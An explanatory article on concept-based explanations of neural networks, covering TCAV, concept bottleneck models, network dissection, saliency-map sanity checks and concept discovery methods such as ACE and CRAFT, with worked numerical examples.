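# Explaining neural networks through high-level concepts, and the difficulty of imposing structure on the explanations

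## What is a concept-based explanation, and how does it differ from marking pixels or words?

A concept-based explanation accounts for the output of a neural network in terms of properties that a person can name or recognise, such as "striped", "black wings" or, in a knee x-ray, "bone spur". It is one of the tools of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable. An image classifier receives the colour values of thousands of pixels, and a language model receives words or pieces of words. The most common explanation methods score each of these raw elements, called input features, by how much it mattered to the output. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that people rarely talk to each other in such units. A pathologist discussing a tissue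 sample, for example, speaks of necrosis or the border of a tumour (*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, 2026).

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) defines a concept as a function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 and 1. A 0 means the property is absent, a 1 means it is present, and values in between indicate degrees. For example, the concept "black wings" should return a number near 1 for a photograph of a crow. The definition deliberately leaves open where the number comes from and whether it is related to the network's prediction.

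### Layers, activations and directions

Researchers have tested many explanation methods on classifiers that identify birds, usually with a public dataset of 11,788 photographs covering 200 species. Such a classifier takes in a photograph, computes a score for each species, and predicts the species with the highest score. It computes the scores through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, applies a simple fixed function and passes the results on. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on the training photographs. The numbers a layer produces for one photograph are its activations, and each position in the layer is a unit, or neuron.

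If a layer has 500 units, its activations for a photograph are 500 numbers, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space gives each unit a weight, and a photograph's position along the direction is the sum of its activations multiplied by their weights. With only two units, activations of (3, 1) and weights of (0.6, 0.8) give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If photographs of black-winged birds tend to score high along some direction and other photographs low, that direction can stand for "black wings". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, coined the term concept activation vector for a direction that separates examples of a concept from other examples. They describe interpretation as a translation from the space of activations to a space of human concepts, and they expect it to leave parts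 of both spaces uncovered.

A single unit is a direction with only one non-zero entry. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) reports work in which a weighted mix of units represented a concept better than any one of them.

Kůr and colleagues express this compactly by cutting the network at a chosen layer. The part below the cut, h, turns a photograph x into activations, and the part above, g, turns activations into scores, so the whole model is f(x) = g(h(x)). A concept reader e takes the activations and returns a value for the concept, e(h(x)). With this notation, we can ask separately whether the activations contain enough information to tell black wings from other wings and whether g uses that information. Showing the first doesn't establish the second because, as Lee and colleagues note, a classifier trained afterwards on a network's activations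 may pick up a mere correlation that the network itself never uses.

### The same prediction explained twice

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph as a frigatebird, a seabird with black wings and a long hooked beak. The simplest way to make a saliency map is to compute how much the frigatebird score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and then colour the pixels by the size of that change. In this example, the map highlights the head and part of a wing. A similar calculation for a text classifier gives each word a weight. A concept-based explanation of the frigatebird prediction would instead be a short list of concepts present in the photograph, such as "black wings" and "hooked beak", with the amount each one raised the score.

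Real lists of this kind are longer and less tidy. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) gives one for a single bird photograph, with each concept's value and its share in the prediction. "Duck-like shape" has a value of 0.79 and contributes 8.9%. "Grey throat" has 0.88 and contributes 8.1%. "Black wings" has 0.86, about as high as the others, but contributes nothing. A reader who saw only the values would wrongly conclude that the black wings had affected the prediction, because a concept's presence and its use in the prediction are separate quantities.

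A saliency map shows which region mattered, but not what the network detected there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker with spotted plumage. The map for that prediction marks the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It doesn't show whether colour, shape or both mattered, and this classifier's maps highlight the head or upper body for nearly every bird. The researchers then traced the prediction back through individual groups of units and looked at the training-style images for which each group mattered most. They found groups that they named "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes". The dots on the body were the most relevant feature for this prediction. The "red spot" group also responded to a red stripe in the tail, which the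 map centred on the head didn't reveal.

The researchers acknowledge that the names in that example are their own reading of the sample images, so naming concepts involves some of the guesswork that reading a map does. A list of concepts alone also omits the locations that a map shows, which is why Achtibat and colleagues show both. Ordinary users share the complaint about maps, though. For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), researchers interviewed 20 users of a bird identification app and showed them mock-up explanations. "It's just highlighting the bird" was a common remark about the heatmaps. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, describes the field as moving from asking where a model looks to asking which concepts it reasons with.

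A more readable explanation is not necessarily more accurate. Bjøru and colleagues treat understandability and fidelity to the model as independent qualities, and warn that people may find an explanation clearer simply because it confirms what they already believed. A birder would describe a frigatebird by its black wings and hooked beak, so an explanation that cites those features will sound right even if the network relied on the sea in the background.

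### The sanity checks of 2018

Interest in concepts came partly from problems with saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output and working down layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, a method that marks coarse regions using the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back, hardly changed. With two other methods, the outline of a junco, a small bird, was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their weights. In a second experiment, the team trained networks on shuffled labels, so there was no real relationship between image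 and label to learn, and some maps still looked plausible. They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without a trained model.

Later work narrowed the finding. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that when a picture contains one centred object, even a random network's map may highlight that object, because the picture contains nothing else to highlight. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on tasks they built with half-deleted digits or two pictures side by side. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that pure noise gets an excellent score on the test, because one sample of noise doesn't resemble another. They also found that Guided Backpropagation beat plain gradients when they hid parts of the image and measured the effect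 on the prediction. They conclude that the test should not be used to rank methods. Neither paper disputes that a map unaffected by the model cannot explain the model.

The methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users seldom see, such as what a method substitutes for a pixel it treats as missing.

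Been Kim, the first author of the concept activation vector paper, also co-wrote the sanity checks, and the revised version of the concept paper cites them in discussing the weaknesses of saliency maps. The checks are evidence against certain saliency maps, but they do not support concept-based explanations. The concept activation vector method also uses gradients, though it takes them along a direction in a layer rather than pixel by pixel, and it requires someone to choose the examples that define the concept.

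### One photograph or a whole class, before training or after

A local explanation concerns one prediction ("why was this photograph classified as a frigatebird?"), while a global explanation concerns a class ("what makes the network predict frigatebird in general?"). Saliency maps are local. Kim and colleagues give the example of two cat photographs whose maps highlight the ears to different degrees, so a person who wants to learn how much ears matter for "cat" has to go through the maps one at a time and form an impression. Concepts make it easier to explain a class because they keep their meaning from one photograph to the next. The pixel in the upper left corner may be a wing in one picture and sky in another, but one can count the share of frigatebird photographs in which "black wings" raises the score. That share may hide exceptions. If it is 90%, the user can't tell from the figure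 alone whether the photograph on the screen belongs to the other 10%.

Methods also differ in when they introduce concepts. Post-hoc methods explain a trained model without changing it, which suits anyone who already has a working network, but the network may never have learned the concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested this on the bird photographs. A linear probe used to read bird attributes from an ordinary classifier had an average error of 9.3%, compared with 3.1 to 3.4% for models that had learned to predict those attributes during training. The alternative is to build the model around concepts from the start. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the concepts and then predicts the species from those concepts alone.

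In a built-in design, the explanation is part of the calculation, so it is less likely to misdescribe the model. Tan et al. (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*, contrast this with post-hoc methods, which they say carry no guarantee of faithfulness. But a built-in design's guarantee covers only the step from concepts to species, because an ordinary, opaque neural network still computes the concepts from the pixels.

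### Who supplies the concepts

The oldest source of concepts is people. For the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes covering traits such as wing colour and beak shape. For knee x-rays, they used ten features that radiologists grade. Human labels are expensive and noisy, so Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data were labelled "black wings", every crow got that label. This removes mistakes, but the label then describes the species and may be wrong for the individual bird in the photograph.

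An algorithm can instead search a network's activations for recurring patterns. One method in the survey by Lee and colleagues cuts images of a class into segments and groups the segments that resemble each other. Nobody has to label anything beforehand, but the groups have no names, so a person must look at examples from each group and decide what it shows, if it shows anything that can be named.

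More recently, researchers have asked a language model for concepts relevant to the task. They then use a second model, such as CLIP, which measures how well a text fits an image, to estimate which concepts each photograph contains. This avoids most of the labelling, but it also produces very large vocabularies; Tan et al. mention 10,000 concepts for a dataset of 200 classes. The concepts tend to be phrases, such as "large red bill with a slightly hooked tip", which contributes 89.09 to one prediction in a comparison of several such models in *VLG-CBM* (2024). A reader has to trust that the image-text model can recognise a slightly hooked tip.

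Concepts supplied by people and discovered concepts can both be built into a model as a bottleneck or used to test a network after training.

### What "structure" means

A concept should at least be accurate, so when the model outputs "black wings", the bird should have black wings. People usually want more than accuracy from an explanation, and in the rest of this discussion we call these further requirements structure.

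The simplest requirement is that each unit have one meaning. A bottleneck model assigns one unit to each concept by design. Units in ordinary networks often don't have a single meaning, and Lee and colleagues describe a method that labels them with logical combinations of concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

The unit should also contain only information about its concept. A "black wings" value of 0.86 should represent only the model's confidence that the wings are black. If the model has learned to use 0.86 for crows and 0.91 for frigatebirds, the value also encodes the species, and "because the wings are black" is no longer the whole explanation. Researchers call this extra information leakage.

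A model should also base its prediction of a concept on the part of the image that the concept describes. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, examined a bottleneck model that gave one bird an 86.4% probability of having a "grey forehead". A saliency map for that concept highlighted the underside of the bird's body. When they removed the bird's head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%, so the model could hardly have been judging the forehead. To measure the problem across a dataset, they draw a box around the peak of each concept's map and count how often the box contains the correct body part. Any flaw in the saliency method also affects this score, but removing the head tests the model directly, without relying on a map.

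Other requirements concern the relations between concepts. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025), standard bottleneck models treat concepts as independent of each other. This assumption is plainly false for birds. In the list that gave "black wings" no contribution, the values for black nape, black back, black crown and black forehead are all above 0.99, because the bird is black on top. A hierarchy would put a general concept such as "black upper parts" above the specific ones, and a graph could record any other dependence, such as one concept making another more likely.

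Logical rules are stricter. A rule might state that a wing cannot be both entirely black and entirely white, or it might define one concept through others. For example, Lee and colleagues define a long freight train as anything that is both a long train and a freight train. If a model reports a long train and a freight train but no long freight train, its output is contradictory, and a user can notice this without seeing the picture.

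High accuracy on the concepts does not guarantee any of these. The grey forehead may well have been the correct answer for that species. None of the ten concept-based designs that Sinha and Zhang compared had all six of the properties they considered, which included resistance to leakage, organised relations between concepts and robustness to small changes in the input.

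## How can a person's own concept be tested inside a trained network?

Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras. Its training data had no "striped" label, so its outputs don't directly show whether it does. A widely used way to find out is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Kim and colleagues introduced both the method and the vectors. This post-hoc method requires access to the network's activations and gradients.

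### From example images to a score

The user defines the concept by collecting examples of it, such as photographs of striped objects, along with a set of random images for contrast. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. In one test, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, found with a search engine. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer.

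A linear classifier then learns to separate the striped images from the random ones by dividing the space of activations in two with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side.

To test whether the zebra score depends on this direction, the user takes a photograph of a zebra and calculates how the score would change if its activations moved a tiny step along the vector. The calculation uses the gradient, a list with one number per unit that gives the rate at which the zebra score rises as that unit's activation rises. With the network cut into h and g as before, and g giving only the zebra score, the sensitivity of photograph x to the concept vector v is:

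S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

The dot means we multiply matching entries and add the results. Suppose a layer has two units, the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one zebra photograph is (1.0, −0.5). The sensitivity is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2. This is positive, so moving the activations slightly in the striped direction would raise the zebra score.

The TCAV score for a class is the share of its photographs with a positive sensitivity. If four out of five zebra photographs have one, the score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of the sensitivities, so a sensitivity of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction. Kim and colleagues note that one could define a score that includes size. The tested concepts may also leave out the one that matters most. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Human-Centered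 Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that a high score shows that a concept is related to the prediction, but not that the tested concepts are enough to explain it.

Users can also compare related concepts by replacing the random images with examples of the alternatives. For example, a classifier that separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones gives a vector for what is specific to stripes. According to Yeh and colleagues, these relative vectors are good for finding the most relevant concept in a group, but not for deciding whether a concept is relevant at all.

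### Ruling out accidental results

A linear classifier will produce a boundary even between two sets of random images, and the resulting vector may get a high score by accident. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new random set each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, given the spread of the scores. They also apply a stricter threshold, called a Bonferroni correction, because running several tests makes a false alarm more likely. In one layer, the test eliminated "dotted" despite its high score for zebras.

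More recent studies measure the baseline instead of assuming that it is 0.5. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) usually train 30 vectors per concept, plus a group of vectors that separate random images from other random images. They accept a concept only if the two groups' average scores differ in a t-test at p < 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the true averages were equal. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) uses a similar procedure, with 20 runs per concept and a correction for testing seven concepts.

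A concept that passes has a consistent effect in the chosen layer. The test can't establish that the vector represents what its label says.

### What the scores revealed

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two popular image classifiers. As they expected, red was important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. A "female" concept was also highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. For "dumbbell", the concept "arms" scored higher than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which a picture generated from a dumbbell neuron included an arm holding the weight.

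One test compared TCAV with a known answer, using a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. Four networks were trained on versions with different shares of wrong captions, then tested on pictures without captions. A network that had relied on captions should do badly on these. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture concept. This supports the method, but in an easy case, since a caption and a cucumber have little in common.

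TCAV helped explain why a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, often rated mild cases as moderate. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a relatively high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the moderate grade. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight.

A TCAV score describes a class, so it can't explain why the network got one particular photograph wrong. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, use the same vectors to explain individual mistakes. When a network labels a zebra as an African hunting dog, they search for a small combination of concept vectors that restores the correct label when added to the activations. If the combination consists mostly of "stripes", the stripes in the photograph were probably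 too faint. The search can't add a concept that the photograph already contains, or add more of a concept than the training images show. They trained 170 vectors on 100 positive and 100 negative examples each, and dropped the two with accuracy below 70% on new images. They then trained networks on deliberately biased data, such as dogs that appeared only in snow. The method identified the bias from a single misclassified photograph.

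### Labelling single neurons

Network dissection starts from a neuron and looks for the concept that fits it best. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) combined several image collections into Broden, a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept.

In the convolutional networks the researchers studied, each unit produces a coarse map of activations, one for each region of the image. For each unit, the researchers set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset. They enlarge the map to the size of the image, keep the regions above the threshold, and compare them with the regions labelled "lamp", "sky" and so on. They measure the overlap by intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they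 cover. The unit gets the label with the highest value, and counts as a detector if that value is above 0.04.

This threshold is low. If a unit marks 100 pixels and the lamps in the pictures cover 100 pixels, eight shared pixels are enough to meet it, because the two regions together cover 192 pixels and 8/192 is about 0.042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

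Human raters also judged the labels. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones. Broden has few names for the simple patterns that early layers detect, and a unit can't get the right label if the dataset doesn't contain it.

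Bau and colleagues also used network dissection to test whether single neurons match concepts better than other directions in a layer do. They randomly rotated the space of a 256-unit layer in a scene classifier, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old units. This loses no information, and a network that reverses the rotation afterwards makes exactly the same predictions. But the number of distinct concepts that matched an axis fell by 80%. Training had therefore aligned some units with concepts, even though the network's accuracy didn't depend on the alignment.

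Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, also reduced the number of detectors considerably, while accuracy stayed at about 50%. Training a network to be accurate therefore doesn't guarantee that each unit will have one meaning.

### Concepts that occupy several places

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate examples of a concept from other images. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect a network's activations to be arranged this way. In a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows, a layer with two units might place the tigers around (1, 1), the zebras around (−1, −1), the lions around (1, −1) and the cows around (−1, 1). A straight line can separate each animal from the other three, so the classifier works. But the striped animals are in opposite corners, so no straight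 line can separate them from the lions and cows.

Crabbé and van der Schaar represent a concept as a region that may consist of several clusters. The region contains the points that are closer, on average, to the positive examples than to the negative ones. In practice, they train a support vector classifier, whose curved boundary depends on only some of the examples. Their replacement for the TCAV score, called TCAR, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

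TCAR scores tracked the true share of examples in each class that show the concept, according to human labels, more closely than TCAV scores did. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on handwritten digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds. TCAV also mistakenly linked the American crow to yellow wings.

These figures favour TCAR partly because, like the human labels, it measures how often the concept is present. TCAV is meant to measure whether the class score responds to the concept. A concept can appear in every image of a class without the network using it, so the correlations don't show which score better describes how the network classifies images. They still suggest that curved regions locate concepts more accurately, and the classifiers' accuracy on new images supports this.

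A single direction in a network's activations is sometimes enough to detect a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on data from 171,942 men to predict deaths from prostate cancer. Linear classifiers could identify the five cancer grades from its activations with an accuracy of 90 to 100%. The network wasn't given the grade, but it was given the two scores that doctors use to calculate it.

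### Small changes in the vector

A new set of random images gives a slightly different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, showed that the variance of the vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random images, so using ten times as many should reduce it to about a tenth.

*α-TCAV* (2026) points out that the TCAV score doesn't necessarily become stable at the same rate, because the score depends only on whether each sensitivity is positive. In the example above, the vector (0.6, 0.8) gave a sensitivity of 0.2. A similar vector, (0.4, 0.92), gives 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.92 × (−0.5) = −0.06, so the photograph no longer counts towards the score. If many photographs have sensitivities near zero, a small change in the vector can change the score a lot. The paper proposes replacing the strict count with a smooth function.

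### Different answers from different layers

The user also has to choose a layer. Nicolson and colleagues examined whether vectors for "striped" in two different layers can represent the same thing. They call two vectors consistent if adding the first to the earlier layer changes the later layer in the same way as adding the second there directly. They proved that this can hold for all inputs only if the calculation between the layers is linear, or linear plus a function whose output repeats each time the first vector is added to its input.

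Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition because many of them replace negative numbers with 0 between layers. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 then raises the result by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the result at 0, so no single vector in the next layer can reproduce both effects.

Different layers can give contradictory scores for the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues created Elements, a dataset of artificial images with coloured, patterned shapes, in which they control what defines each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. Linear classifiers recognised the shapes in both layers with over 93% accuracy, so a user would have no reason to distrust either result.

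To see how common this is, they calculated a score that is 1 when all layers agree on the direction of the influence, 0.5 when six of eight agree, and 0 when they are evenly split. The mean score was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of concepts and classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. However, 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. *E-TCAV* (2026) also reports disagreement between layers.

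Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, but not those followed only by linear steps. In such a layer, the gradient of the class score is the same for every image, so each vector gets a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1.

### Concepts mixed with other concepts

A concept's vector may represent more than the concept it is labelled with. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align: it is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Nicolson and colleagues trained one network on images in which every combination of colour, shape and pattern was equally likely, and another on images in which only triangles could be red. In the second network, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" became somewhat similar. In a third network, trained on images in which all triangles were red and no other shapes were, the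 two vectors were nearly as similar as vectors computed repeatedly for the same concept.

The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and shape, and in the first network only those two concepts scored high in several layers. In the second network, "red" scored high as well. That network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so the researchers doubt that it used colour. They attribute the high score for "red" to the overlap between the vectors.

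Their argument leaves some room for doubt. In the second dataset, everything red is a triangle, so a network could treat red as additional evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. TCAV can't distinguish between a network that does this and one whose vectors merely overlap. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the general problem that a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

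Concepts that exclude each other also affect each other's vectors. In Elements, the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "green" and "blue", so it meant something like "red and neither green nor blue".

Nicolson and colleagues recommend calculating the similarities between related concepts and checking whether they make sense. With ImageNet, the vector for "sidewalk" was similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". The similarity to "hedge" makes sense because many of the example photographs showed hedges beside a road or path.

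### Stripes on the left and stripes on the right

In a convolutional layer, the activations and the concept vector both keep the rough layout of the image. Nicolson and colleagues calculate the length of the part of the vector at each position and map the results. When the example images contained the concept only on the right, the lengths were large on the right and close to zero elsewhere.

They then trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". The vector for stripes on the left scored high for this class, while the one for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. A user can create a location-dependent vector by accident, for instance if most of the examples show the concept in the centre. Users can also make such vectors deliberately to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears.

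### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues also applied their checks to a network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. They used medical concepts from an expert-labelled dataset, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and added three features that might mislead the network, including a ruler in the picture and dark corners.

The linear classifiers recognised the medical concepts with an accuracy of only 50 to 65% when the negative examples were random images, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when the negative examples were images that the experts had marked as lacking the concept. But the similarities between the new vectors made little sense. "Regular vascular structures" had a positive similarity with only one other concept, "irregular vascular structures" (0.11). The researchers suspect this is because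 both vectors had the same negative examples.

The TCAV scores nevertheless looked reasonable, and a user who saw only the scores would probably have accepted them. Many scores were consistent across layers, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. But Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical vectors can produce meaningful scores.

The misleading features were easier to detect, with 80 to 90% accuracy, but the results weren't much clearer. The ruler seemed to make a melanoma prediction more likely in one layer and less likely in another, although detection accuracy in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. The 2026 audit of melanoma classifiers takes two of these precautions. It draws the random images from the same pool as the concept examples and holds out a quarter of each set to measure the vector's accuracy.

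### Dependence on the probe dataset

The positive examples matter at least as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene classifier twice, using two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. They trained vectors for 32 concepts that appear in both, such as "ceiling" and "rock". The vectors recognised their concepts well. Given one image with the concept and one without, a vector ranks the image with the concept higher 92% of the time on average for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal.

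But the mean cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, so this similarity is little more than would be expected by chance. In a layer of that size, many directions separate rocks from other things, and which one is found depends on the pictures. The researchers compared the vectors rather than the TCAV scores calculated from them, so the effect on the scores could be smaller.

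Network dissection had the same problem. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly to some concept in both datasets, 60 received very different labels depending on the dataset. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. In most of these cases, the neuron's value for the other dataset's concept was below the threshold of 0.04, which suggests that it was not simply responding to both concepts.

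Pascal and ADE20k contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images often show little more than a person or an animal on a bed. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. For tissue images, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends using several sets of examples, new examples from other hospitals or scanners, and control concepts that should have no effect. It describes TCAV as still largely a research tool in that field.

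### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then infers the room. This is implausible if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore compared how well models learn to recognise each. They used normalised average precision, which measures how reliably a model ranks the right images first and adjusts for how common each label is.

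The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers use them to explain. For the bird dataset, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. One method explained "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network was trained on the class labels, whereas a linear model had to recognise the concepts from features that another network had learned for a different task. But using features from a scene classifier made no significant difference, and the gaps are large. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend explaining a class only with concepts that are easier to learn than the class. They consider this necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

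## How can concepts be discovered without anyone naming them first?

TCAV and network dissection can only find concepts that someone has already thought of and collected examples for. If a network recognises chainsaws partly by the jeans of the people holding them, a user who tests only "blade" and "engine" will miss this. In discovery methods, an algorithm first finds the patterns, and a person or a language model then names them.

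### One equation behind the methods

Researchers run many images, or pieces of images, through the network and record the activations at one layer. They arrange the numbers in a table A, with one row for each image and one column for each unit, and approximate it by the product of two other tables:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

Each column of W is a direction in the layer's activations and stands for a possible concept. Each row of U shows how much of each direction is present in one image. The raised T means that we swap W's rows and columns before multiplying. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) treats the main discovery methods for images as versions of this problem.

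Suppose a layer has three units, the direction for "saw blade" is (2, 1, 0) and the direction for "leaves" is (0, 1, 3). A picture of a blade in front of some leaves produces the activations (2, 3, 6). This equals 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 3), so the picture's row in U is (1, 2).

Nobody knows U or W beforehand, so the algorithm searches for the pair that minimizes the squared differences between A and U Wᵀ. Many pairs may fit about equally well, so each method adds its own restrictions, which partly determine the concepts it finds.

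### ACE: clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a method that removed the need to collect examples by hand. ACE cuts photographs of one class into segments of several sizes. It enlarges each segment to the network's usual input size, fills the area around it with a fixed value, and records the network's activations. It then groups segments with similar activations.

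*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that uses ACE, takes 50 images of a class by default and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. This produces about 7,250 segments, which the tool sorts into ten clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

Some clusters contain stray segments, so ACE removes those that don't resemble the rest. For example, almost every photograph of a police van shows asphalt, so asphalt forms a solid cluster, but ACE discards grass that appears in only one photograph. ACE then ranks the remaining clusters by their TCAV scores.

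In the equation, the columns of W are the cluster centres, and each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, because a segment can belong to only one cluster. The picture of the blade and the leaves has activations (2, 3, 6), which are closer to (0, 1, 3) than to (2, 1, 0), so k-means would group it with the leaves and omit the blade from its description.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) lists further weaknesses. The network also reacts to the fill around a segment, which may distort the activations. The user has to choose the layer, and removing outliers discards information. Removing them seems especially risky when investigating mistakes, since a pattern that appears in only a few photographs may be why the network got them wrong.

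### CRAFT: several concepts in one picture

CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization) starts from all the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies. Fel and colleagues include the errors because they want to explain the model, and correct predictions alone could hide its biases. They replace ACE's segments with rectangular crops enlarged to full size. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so these are closer to the training data than a segment surrounded by a blank area.

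The method then applies non-negative matrix factorisation, which solves the equation above with no negative numbers in U or W. A crop can now contain several concepts in different amounts, and concepts can only add together, not cancel out. For the class "chain saw", the researchers kept six concepts, which they interpreted as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

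An earlier method by Zhang and colleagues also factorised activations, but it treated each position in the image separately. According to Fel and colleagues, this could make grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom separate concepts. CRAFT averages the activations over each crop, which removes the information about position.

To reduce the dependence on one layer, CRAFT can repeat the factorisation. The activations of images in the same class become more alike in a classifier's later layers, so distinct concepts may merge there. If a concept makes no sense to the user, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which gives narrower sub-concepts. In the researchers' experiments, people found the sub-concepts more coherent than the original concept. The user's choice of which concepts to split can still affect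 the explanation.

CRAFT also changed how importance is measured. Fel and colleagues argue that the gradients behind TCAV scores become noisier the further a layer is from the output. They instead multiply the amounts in U by random numbers, rebuild the activations, and run the rest of the network to see how much the class score varies. Fel and colleagues summarise the effect of concept i with the total Sobol index, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

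Sᵢ = E[Var(score | all other concepts fixed)] / Var(score)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when only concept i can change. Suppose we switch each concept on or off at random with equal probability, and "blade" adds 3 to the chainsaw score while "jeans" adds 1. The variances are 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, so the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the score instead rises only when both concepts are present, each has an index of 2/3. The indices then add up to more than 1 because the measure counts a joint effect once for each concept involved.

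Unlike a gradient, this test measures the effect of large changes. But removing "blade" from every chainsaw may produce activations that no real photograph would, and the network's output on those may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

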